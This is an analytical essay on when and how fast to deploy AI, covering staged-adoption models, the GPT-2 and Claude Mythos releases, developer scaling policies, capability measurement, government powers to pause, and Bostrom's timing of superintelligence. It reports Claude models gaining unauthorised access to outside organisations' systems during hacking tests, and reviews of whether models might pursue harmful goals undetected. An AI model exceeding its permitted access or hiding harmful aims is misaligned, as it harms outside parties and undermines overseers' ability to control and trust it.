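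If people cannot stop using the technology, the planner has to compromise, because full use would reveal any harm too late to act on it and no use would reveal nothing. The prospect of learning should therefore lead a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% to hold back from full use, and one who puts it at 26% to allow some use of a technology they would otherwise reject.

The laboratory rows are consistent with Acemoglu and Lensman, because information that arrives without adoption gives no reason to adopt early, and gives a reason to wait when adoption is irreversible. Gans's argument for speed is therefore strongest when people can discover the harm only by using the technology. At a 30% chance of harm, a planner who waits for a perfect laboratory gets the full 6.3, compared with 4.3 from early use. Waiting is still better than early use if the laboratory would find only 80% of harms,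 but not if it would find 70%.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Generative AI in schools, for example, may make assessment harder and demotivate students at first, but it may also give them new ways to learn. In a later commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

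### Limiting the speed of a firm that knows more

A company usually decides how fast to expand, and it may know more than the government. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns, both by waiting and by doing, whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. The firm cannot reverse an increase in scale. It is more willing to take risks than society, because it does not bear all of the harm or because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's.

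Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It caps deployment at that path, lets the firm go more slowly without penalty, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. In the irreversible case above, where use reveals any harm and the chance of harm is 26%, such a cap would start at 47% of full use, then rise to 100% if no harm appeared and stay at 47% otherwise.

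They prove that no other system of taxes or limits gives society a better result in the worst case, when the firm's information and interests are as unhelpful as possible. To see why, suppose society gains 1 per unit of scale if the technology is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful, and the firm bears only half of that loss. The regulator puts the chance of safety at 80% and caps the scale at 10 units. If the firm learns nothing, it scales up to the cap, and society gains 10 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2) = 4 on average.

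Now suppose the firm privately learns something about the technology's safety. It will choose to stop before the cap only if it thinks the chance of safety is below 50%. Society would want it to stop at any chance below 67%, so society benefits whenever the firm chooses to stop. At a 60% chance, the firm will continue although society would prefer it to stop, but the cap limits the loss. Averaged over everything the firm might learn, always going to the cap would still be worth 4, and the firm's decisions to stop early can only improve on that.

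A tax could do better if the regulator knew the firm's interests. In the example, a tax of one third per unit would make the firm stop when its confidence that the technology is safe fell below exactly 67%. But if the firm bore all of the harm, the same tax would make it stop below 78%. Suppose the firm's private news will either make it certain that the technology is safe or leave it 77% sure. It will then expand only about 13% of the time, and society will gain 1.3 on average instead of 4.

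The guarantee holds only if the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, because a cap cannot speed up a firm that is too cautious. A regulator who has a good idea of what the firm will learn might do better on average with another rule, because the worst case may be unlikely.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) used an earlier model, in which the best guarantee comes from an up-front fee and a fixed quota on development, or an adjustable quota if the regulator is also learning. The newer paper includes learning from the passage of time. It also shows that, if the firm can choose from only a limited number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator will never have reason to replace with a better one. The result does not determine how strict the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, in hindsight,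 the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, and that society may still be some distance from needing any such policy.

### Deploying, piloting or waiting

A company that wants to use AI faces a different risk, that a system it installs today will soon be out of date. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), the company can deploy now at an unrecoverable cost I, wait one period to see how much AI improves, or pay a smaller amount p for a pilot and then decide.

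Let m be the quality of AI today, M its uncertain quality next period, and M̄ the average of M. The company's skill at using AI is k, and operating a system brings in its skill multiplied by the quality of the AI. Deployment raises the company's skill by d, and a pilot raises it by ℓ. The discount factor is δ. With a scaling constant set to 1, the values of deploying, waiting and piloting are

Deploy = km − I + δ(k + d)[m + ρ(M̄ − m)]

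Wait = δE[max(kM − I, 0)]

Pilot = −p + δE[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0)].

Here ρ is the share of future progress that an installed system can capture without new investment. It is close to 1 if the company can easily replace the underlying model, and close to 0 if the whole system depends on today's model. The zeros in the other two formulas represent the option not to deploy if AI does not improve enough.

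Tewari's main example sets k = 0.8, I = 2, δ = 0.95, m = 1, d = 0.2, ℓ = 0.4 and p = 0.12.

| Average quality next period | Share of progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

In the first row, the company should run a pilot. If it only waits, AI will have to reach a quality of 2.5 before deployment is worthwhile, but the skill it gains from a pilot lowers that threshold to about 1.67. If the installed system could capture 80% of future progress, the company should deploy at once. Piloting and deploying at once are equally good when the system could capture about 48%. When expected progress is faster, as in the last row, that break-even share rises to about 73%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason to delay full deployment, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's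 model, but here the concern is obsolescence rather than danger.

A pilot is better than waiting if

p < δE[max((k + ℓ)M − I, 0) − max(kM − I, 0)].

The right side is how much the pilot's lessons improve the later decision. In the first row it is about 0.22, so a pilot costing 0.12 is worthwhile. A pilot that produces only an impressive demonstration has an ℓ close to zero and fails this test. Tewari recommends pilots that teach a company what it will still need to know after the model changes, such as how to measure the quality of the output.

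The figures are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The model assumes the company knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and it leaves out harm to anyone outside the company.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies pilots that test for harm to society. A developer releases its system to a limited group, then releases it widely or withdraws it. In the model, the first testers provide the most information. For example, if a test on a million people were certain to give a result, a test on 10,000 might have a 10% chance of giving one. Developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot observe their beliefs. Making developers pay for any damage is then not enough, because optimists expect to pay little. Requiring a test and letting the regulator decide on wider release afterwards achieves the best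 result for society, even if the regulator doesn't know what developers believe.

### Harm that comes without warning

The planners in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Gans's both become more confident when nothing bad happens. This is less safe if harm is abrupt, because the first sign of danger may be the disaster itself. In Gans's example where the chance of harm is 30% and people can stop using the technology, early adoption is worthwhile only because the damage in the first period is limited to 40. If that damage were more than about 54, society should not adopt the technology, even though it could stop immediately afterwards.

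Koh and Sanguanmoo describe how a firm can misjudge a technology whose harms are abrupt. Each step without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident, just enough to take another step that society would not want. They call this "weak optimism" and show that it can lead to unlimited losses if the regulator does nothing or relies on a simple tax. A hard quota prevents this, whatever the firm believes. An adjustable quota is less protective if the regulator also treats the lack of a disaster as strong evidence of safety and keeps raising the quota.

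Slowing down also does not reduce every kind of danger. Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates "state hazard", the danger of each month spent with a system of a given ability, from "step hazard", the danger of moving to a more capable one. A slower pace leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard.

Suppose that moving to the next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each month of using the present one has a 0.5% chance. If the developer waits 6 months before moving, the total risk is about 13%. If it waits 12 months and learns nothing, the total risk is about 15%. But if safety research during the extra 6 months halves the danger of the move, the total risk is only about 11%. Delay can be worthwhile even if no warning will come, as long as people use the time to make the next system safer.

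The benefit of delay depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan uses a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing safety research first, and continuing it while development catches up, lowers the chance to 8% without delaying any milestone by more than a year. This holds even if the research is somewhat less productive than the scenario assumes. If it is much less productive, no policy can keep both the monthly danger and the delay within the limits Gan sets.

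### Harm that appears late

A harm that takes years to appear weakens the case for learning through use. In the Gans example, early adoption at a 30% chance of harm was worth 4.3 because full use was certain to reveal any harm before the second period. If the chance of revealing it by then is below about 47%, society should not adopt early, because people would suffer the damage in the first period without learning enough to avoid it in the second.

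Late harm can also mislead a planner who learns by waiting, because the lack of a disaster is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous technology would probably have caused one by then. With Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, five years without a disaster lower the chance that the technology is dangerous from 20% to about 16%. But if a dangerous technology never causes a disaster in its first five years, the planner has learned nothing and should still put the chance at 20%.

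Some harms may appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, a possibility that Koh and Sanguanmoo include in their model. A brief release to millions of people and a ten-year trial with a few hundred could both look safe, even if ten years of use by millions would be unsafe. A regulator worried about such a harm needs to keep a fairly large release at the same size for some time before allowing it to grow.

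In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the harm measured in a short test can differ from the long-run harm, and even a successful test leaves some uncertainty. It can therefore be right to withdraw a system that seems only slightly harmful if the test leaves enough doubt about how bad its long-run harm might be.

### Regulators who learn slowly

A regulator who learns slowly should sometimes set a looser limit and sometimes a stricter one. In the irreversible Gans example with a 20% chance of harm, a regulator who will see the results of early use should allow 69% of full use at first, while one who will never see them should allow 100%, because waiting would bring no new information. With a 26% chance of harm, the best limit is 47% for the regulator who will see the results and zero for the one who won't. In both cases, society does worse than it would with a better-informed regulator.

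Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee still holds when the regulator learns slowly, because it doesn't rely on information the regulator lacks. But it becomes less valuable, since if the firm discovers that a technology is safe and the regulator does not, the cap stays low and society loses the benefits. Telling the regulator may not help, because a firm that wants to expand has a reason to report good news whether or not it is true. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the results of a required test are public, so the regulator learns them as soon as the developer does.

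A regulator may also discover a harm quickly but take a long time to act on it. Suppose full use in the Gans example reveals any harm before the second period, but withdrawing the technology takes time. With a 30% chance of harm, early adoption is worth 4.3 if withdrawal is immediate. It is worth nothing if withdrawal takes a little over half of the second period, because the damage continues until then. A government that wants to learn about AI by letting people use it therefore needs a way to stop that use quickly.

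## Releasing AI models step by step

A developer can widen access to an AI model in stages and stop if something goes wrong. Usually, only the company that trained the model can use it at first. The company may then offer it to selected testers, then to a limited group of customers, and then to the general public, while still running it on computers the company controls. Some developers finally publish the model's weights (its trained parameters), so that anyone can download and run it.

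| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | The model, but not anything it has already done to outside systems |
| Selected testers | Whether outside experts find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards | The testers' access |
| Limited access | How skilled users apply the model to their own systems | Access, but not what users have learned from the model |
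| General access | Rare failures, new kinds of misuse, effects on the public | Access, at a growing cost to people who rely on it |
| Downloadable weights | What independent researchers find and how people modify the model | Future versions only |

Even testing before release can cause harm outside the company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts.

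### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published the weights of only its smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Many language researchers disliked the decision. Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that some saw it as a way to attract press coverage.

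Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that, after nine months, OpenAI said people found GPT-2's writing convincing and others could adapt the model for misuse, but it had found minimal evidence of misuse. OpenAI also said it had learned about beneficial uses and gained from working with outside partners.

The plan did include a chance to stop. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the largest one. But by then the delay gave less protection, because VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had spoken with five organisations that had replicated the model. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The lack of misuse was also limited evidence about the full model,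 because a larger model may have abilities that a smaller one doesn't.

### Claude Mythos in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company considered it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic offered it only through a programme called Project Glasswing (Fortune, 2026). Partners used it to find and fix flaws in systems they owned or maintained, before attackers could get similar models. Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their requests, according to notes on the model's documentation titled *Project Glasswing*. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

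Anthropic also used the delay to prepare safeguards. On 9 June, less than three months after the restricted launch, it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Vetted partners received a separate model, Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

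Defenders had a short head start. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, describes a September finding by an American AI developer that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anyone could download the Zhipu model's weights, five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release.

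If defenders fix a fifth of the remaining serious flaws each month, they will have fixed about 67% of the initial flaws after five months and 74% after six. Restricting a model adds little protection once an equally capable one is public, so the benefit of a limited release depends on how much work defenders finish before then.

The article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch to GPT-2's, in which a company promoted a model's dangers while withholding it, and notes that society later adjusted to much stronger language models. The comparison is a fair warning against taking a developer's fears as proof. But the House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in autumn 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The kind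 of harm Anthropic feared has therefore occurred, though with a different model.

### Rules that tie release to test results

Leading developers have published rules for what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still current in early December. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

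| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, to sabotage important work, or to automate research | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research |
| What the company must do | Publish regular reports weighing risks against benefits; delay in some situations | Have safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Add safeguards and review a safety case before general release |
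| Room to change or relax it | The board can amend it, and promised delays depend on competitors | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adoption may depend on whether other developers take similar measures |

OpenAI's framework is the closest to a gate, because it rules out releasing a model with High ability until safeguards are in place. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 showed that the framework's triggers can have real effects. DeepMind's framework can stop a release if the company's own reviewers reject the safety case, so its strictness depends on those reviewers.

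Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic loosened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay models that can automate AI research in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a careless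 rival, which is when a gate would be most useful. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would decide. The board and an independent trust must also approve going ahead if the case for it relies heavily on risks other developers already create.

Anthropic can also move the threshold. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026 and revised its definition of automated research in two of them. Under the July definition, a model does not cross the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. A company should correct a badly drawn threshold as it learns, but managers who are unwilling to stop a project also tend to redefine its goals. Outsiders can judge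 a change more easily if the company publishes it before any model comes close to the threshold.

None of the thresholds in the July policy concerns hacking, so the restriction on Mythos Preview shows that a company can hold back a model without a written trigger. A company can also fail to apply a safeguard it has promised. Anthropic introduced filters against help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on one channel that contractors used. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August risk report, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it.

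### Why gates depend on measurement

A company can apply a threshold only if it can tell whether a model has crossed it. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks one, testers need to see it try and fail at tasks it would complete if it had the ability. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) gave it 38 of the group's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR used other evidence to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

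Such limits are becoming harder to find. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this has grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of paid skilled work, and tasks ten times as long would require 32,000.

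Those tasks have answers that evaluators can check. Research also requires judgment, which is harder to score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that models are still weak at this kind of work, but the evidence depends on expert opinion, which is slower and less consistent than automatic scoring.

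Measurement errors matter most near a threshold. One of Anthropic's triggers is a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Given that range, a company that acts only when it is confident that the rate has doubled would carry on, while one that carries on only when it is confident that the rate has not doubled would act. A company therefore has to specify in its rule what happens when the evidence is unclear.

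METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning about the pace of research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Later in November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

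Measuring whether a model would misuse its abilities may be harder still. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing harmful goals. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A test that would give the same reassuring result for a safe model and a dangerous one can't help decide whether a release should go ahead. The argument from limited ability will also weaken as models become more capable.

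Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing.

### What a developer cannot take back

Publishing weights is irreversible because the developer cannot control other people's copies. Weights can also become public by accident. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers, intending to publish the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after that first release. Built-in safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public. The House committees say that users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

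A company can switch off a hosted model, but this becomes more disruptive as customers build their work around it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company had to apologise to customers when Mythos 5 became unavailable, and later restored access for a group of American organisations with the government's approval. A few specialists can probably manage such an interruption better than millions of businesses could, so the option to withdraw a model is most useful in the early stages, when the model has few users.

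The House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb, for example, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Replacing a model can take months. The government may also struggle to find every copy, because companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products.

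The committees compare this with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about it in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison illustrates how dependence grows, but it does not show that AI models would cost as much to replace. The report is also meant to promote American alternatives, and its three case studies were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common such dependence is.

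A developer cannot switch off model weights that users have already downloaded, but users may still depend on the developer for improvements. The committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A company can limit its dependence by recording where it uses each model and regularly testing a replacement.

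### The case for publishing weights

Open release also has benefits that hosted access cannot fully provide. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) notes that people can adapt open models to languages with too little text to train a separate model. Researchers can examine an open model without the developer's permission and repeat their experiments after the developer stops hosting it. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights partly to help people detect text the model had written. American lawmakers want more open models partly because they give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

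The case for publishing a model's weights at once is strongest when its abilities are already widely available, and weakest when they are new and nobody knows how dangerous they are. Suppose a company can host a model, which brings benefits of 10 a year, or publish its weights, which brings 12 because more people can adapt it. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which would cause harm of 100 a year once the weights were public. Over two years, publishing at once is worth 24 − 0.1 × 200 = 4. If the model is dangerous, suppose a year of hosting would reveal this and cause harm of only 20. The company should then host the model for the first year, publish the weights if it proves safe, and withdraw it if not. That plan is worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 12 = 18.8.

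If a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, however, the harm may happen whatever the company does. Publishing at once would then be better by 2 than waiting a year. But every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so they may all publish dangerous models that none would have released alone.

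## Preparing and keeping the power to slow or stop AI

A developer's own safety rules work only while the developer is willing to follow them. A government could have the power to stop AI without the developer's consent, but it would need information, experts and legal authority, which all take time to acquire. Several proposals from 2026 treat this power as an option. Governments would pay for it now and decide later whether to use it.

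### Radical optionality

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid restrictive rules for now while quickly building the ability to regulate. Both authors work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation.

The first premise is that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may well arrive within ten years. They do not defend it, since others have debated it at length.

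They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or which rules would suit them. Lawmakers have often guessed wrong about new technology. A 1992 American law on home taping became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

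The third premise is that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. Few people who oppose regulation in general would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons.

Finally, Winter and Bullock argue that governments need years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and write flexible laws. If so, a government that waits without preparing may learn that AI is dangerous and be unable to do anything about it, unlike the investor in the 180-or-40 project, who could wait and still act on the news.

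They therefore want developers to report safety-test results and security measures to the government, and to publish information that is less sensitive. They also want protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, better security against the theft of model weights, and more money for the government bodies that test AI. These measures would be a small burden on developers. They estimate that an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

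Most of the measures on this list gather information. Winter and Bullock also suggest conditional rules, which take effect only if a specified event occurs, but they do not propose a specific power to halt a model. They point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to reverse. That slowness also makes it risky to postpone legislation that would let the government stop AI, because without it the government might have good evidence of a danger and no lawful way to respond.

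### Is almost any expense justified?

Winter and Bullock argue that these preparations deserve "almost unlimited" funding, and as much work and political capital as governments can give them. In their view, even a 5% chance that a measure brings some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over.

Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a badly managed transition to advanced AI would cost $100 trillion, and a measure has a 5% chance of making that outcome 0.1 percentage points less likely. The measure's expected value is 0.05 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $5 billion, which would justify a large programme, but not one costing $10 billion. For a $1 billion measure to return a thousand times its cost, it would need a 5% chance of making the bad outcome 20 percentage points less likely.

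Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will put the stakes far above $100 trillion. But this also raises the value of every other way to reduce the danger, such as safety research, so governments still have to compare the options. Some resources are also scarce whatever the budget. Winter and Bullock report that the United States and the European Union struggle to fill technical posts, and a legislature that uses its political capital on one bill has less for the next. Their argument supports spending much more than governments do now, but it doesn't justify ignoring the cost.

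### Rules now, or less power for the state

Many campaigners think preparation is not enough. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). Their letter cites whistleblowers' accounts and a series of incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents. They argue that if openness is voluntary, companies decide how much to reveal.

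Winter and Bullock reply that the most sweeping restrictions, such as a treaty banning advanced AI, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock (2026) adds that people who want strict rules should still prefer radical optionality to the status quo. This argument gives them a good reason to support reporting requirements, but a weaker reason to postpone every standard. Winter and Bullock favour delay because the risks are poorly understood, but we understand some of them better after each incident. A rule against testing hacking agents on internet-connected computers, for example, would not require a forecast of transformative AI.

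Libertarians have the opposite worry, that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise regulators, and that reporting rules and whistleblower protections are hard to abuse. This answer is less convincing for a power to stop AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI development will need to stop, that stopping would then prevent a loss of 1,000, and that an unnecessary stop would cost 50. If the government would stop it in a share u of the cases where this is necessary, and a share w of those where it is not, the power is worth

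0.1 × u × 1,000 − 0.9 × w × 50 = 100u − 45w.

The power is worth 45.5 if the government uses it in 50% of the cases where it is necessary and 10% of the cases where it is not. If the government uses it in only 10% of the necessary cases and 30% of the unnecessary ones, the power is worth −3.5, so society would be better off without it even if it cost nothing to create.

Winter and Bullock worry more about deliberate abuse than overzealous regulation. They believe the US government has misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation, so they do not recommend wider emergency powers. They suggest governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

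### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how long a pause should last if someone could impose one. He considers AI that far exceeds human abilities and might kill everyone, but might also cure most diseases and stop ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In the simplest case, the choice is to launch now or never. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death will fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

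(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the promise of a very long life. If a successful launch added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

Waiting becomes attractive if safety research is reducing the risk. Let p be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let r be the rate at which research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards. The delay that gives people now alive the longest expected life is

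t* = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The following figures come from this formula, using Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk is now 20% (years) | If it is now 50% | If it is now 80% | Risk at launch after the best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 | 69% |
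| 5% | 0 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 32% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1% |

Another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch. The longest delays come when research moves at a moderate pace, because a short delay removes most of the risk if research is very fast, and waiting often achieves too little to be worth the deaths if it is very slow. The best launch date under the model can still be very dangerous. If the risk falls by 10% a year, launching on that date has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

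Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Once developers have a system they could turn into a full superintelligence, researchers can study the system itself and use it to help them. Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown.

Suppose the risk is 20%. A year of research before such a system exists would cut the risk by a tenth, to 18%, while a year of research just afterwards would cut it by 60%, to 8%. As many people would die because of the year's delay in either case. Bostrom therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

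In another version of the model, researchers test the system repeatedly during the pause. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing. As with the gates in staged investment, the tests help only if someone is willing to act on a bad result.

The plan also only works if someone can pause at the end. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and its rivals may launch as soon as they can. A race to reach the capability could make the pause impossible, which is a reason to create the means of pausing first.

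### Whose lives count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that this leaves out too much, especially for a philosopher known for emphasising the distant future. He also argues that the model ignores what living people want, since few would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. At the least, he says, a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk.

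This is a strong objection to launching with a 19% chance of killing everyone. It helps less in deciding how long to wait, because a long delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who will die in the meantime. Bostrom says the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

The model's results are also sensitive to the assumed death rates. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, notes that about 0.75% of people die each year, compared with the 2.5% Bostrom uses. For humanity as a whole, Carlsmith uses a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The next table shows the effect of these different rates when the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

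| Assumption | Best delay (years) | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year | 0.7 | 19% |
| The same, but people discount future years of life at 3% | 2.6 | 15% |
| 0.75% of people die each year | 11.4 | 6% |
| Only humanity's survival counts, with a yearly risk of 0.1% from other causes | 29 | 1% |

The lower death rate fits the next few years, but the actual rate will rise as today's population ages, so neither figure is right for every delay. The last row assumes that safety research keeps making progress for decades and that safe superintelligence would remove all other existential risks. Even so, the range from eight months to 29 years comes from changing only whose survival counts and how quickly people die or discount the future, while the assumptions about AI stay the same.

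Carlsmith concludes that a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence for at least several years. But it should not wait for near-certainty, because other dangers continue during the delay.

### How a pause can fail

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may see it as pointless and refuse a later one that would be useful. If governments exempt military projects, research may move into secret weapons programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are banned, AI may advance very suddenly when the ban ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or enforcing it might require dangerous surveillance powers.

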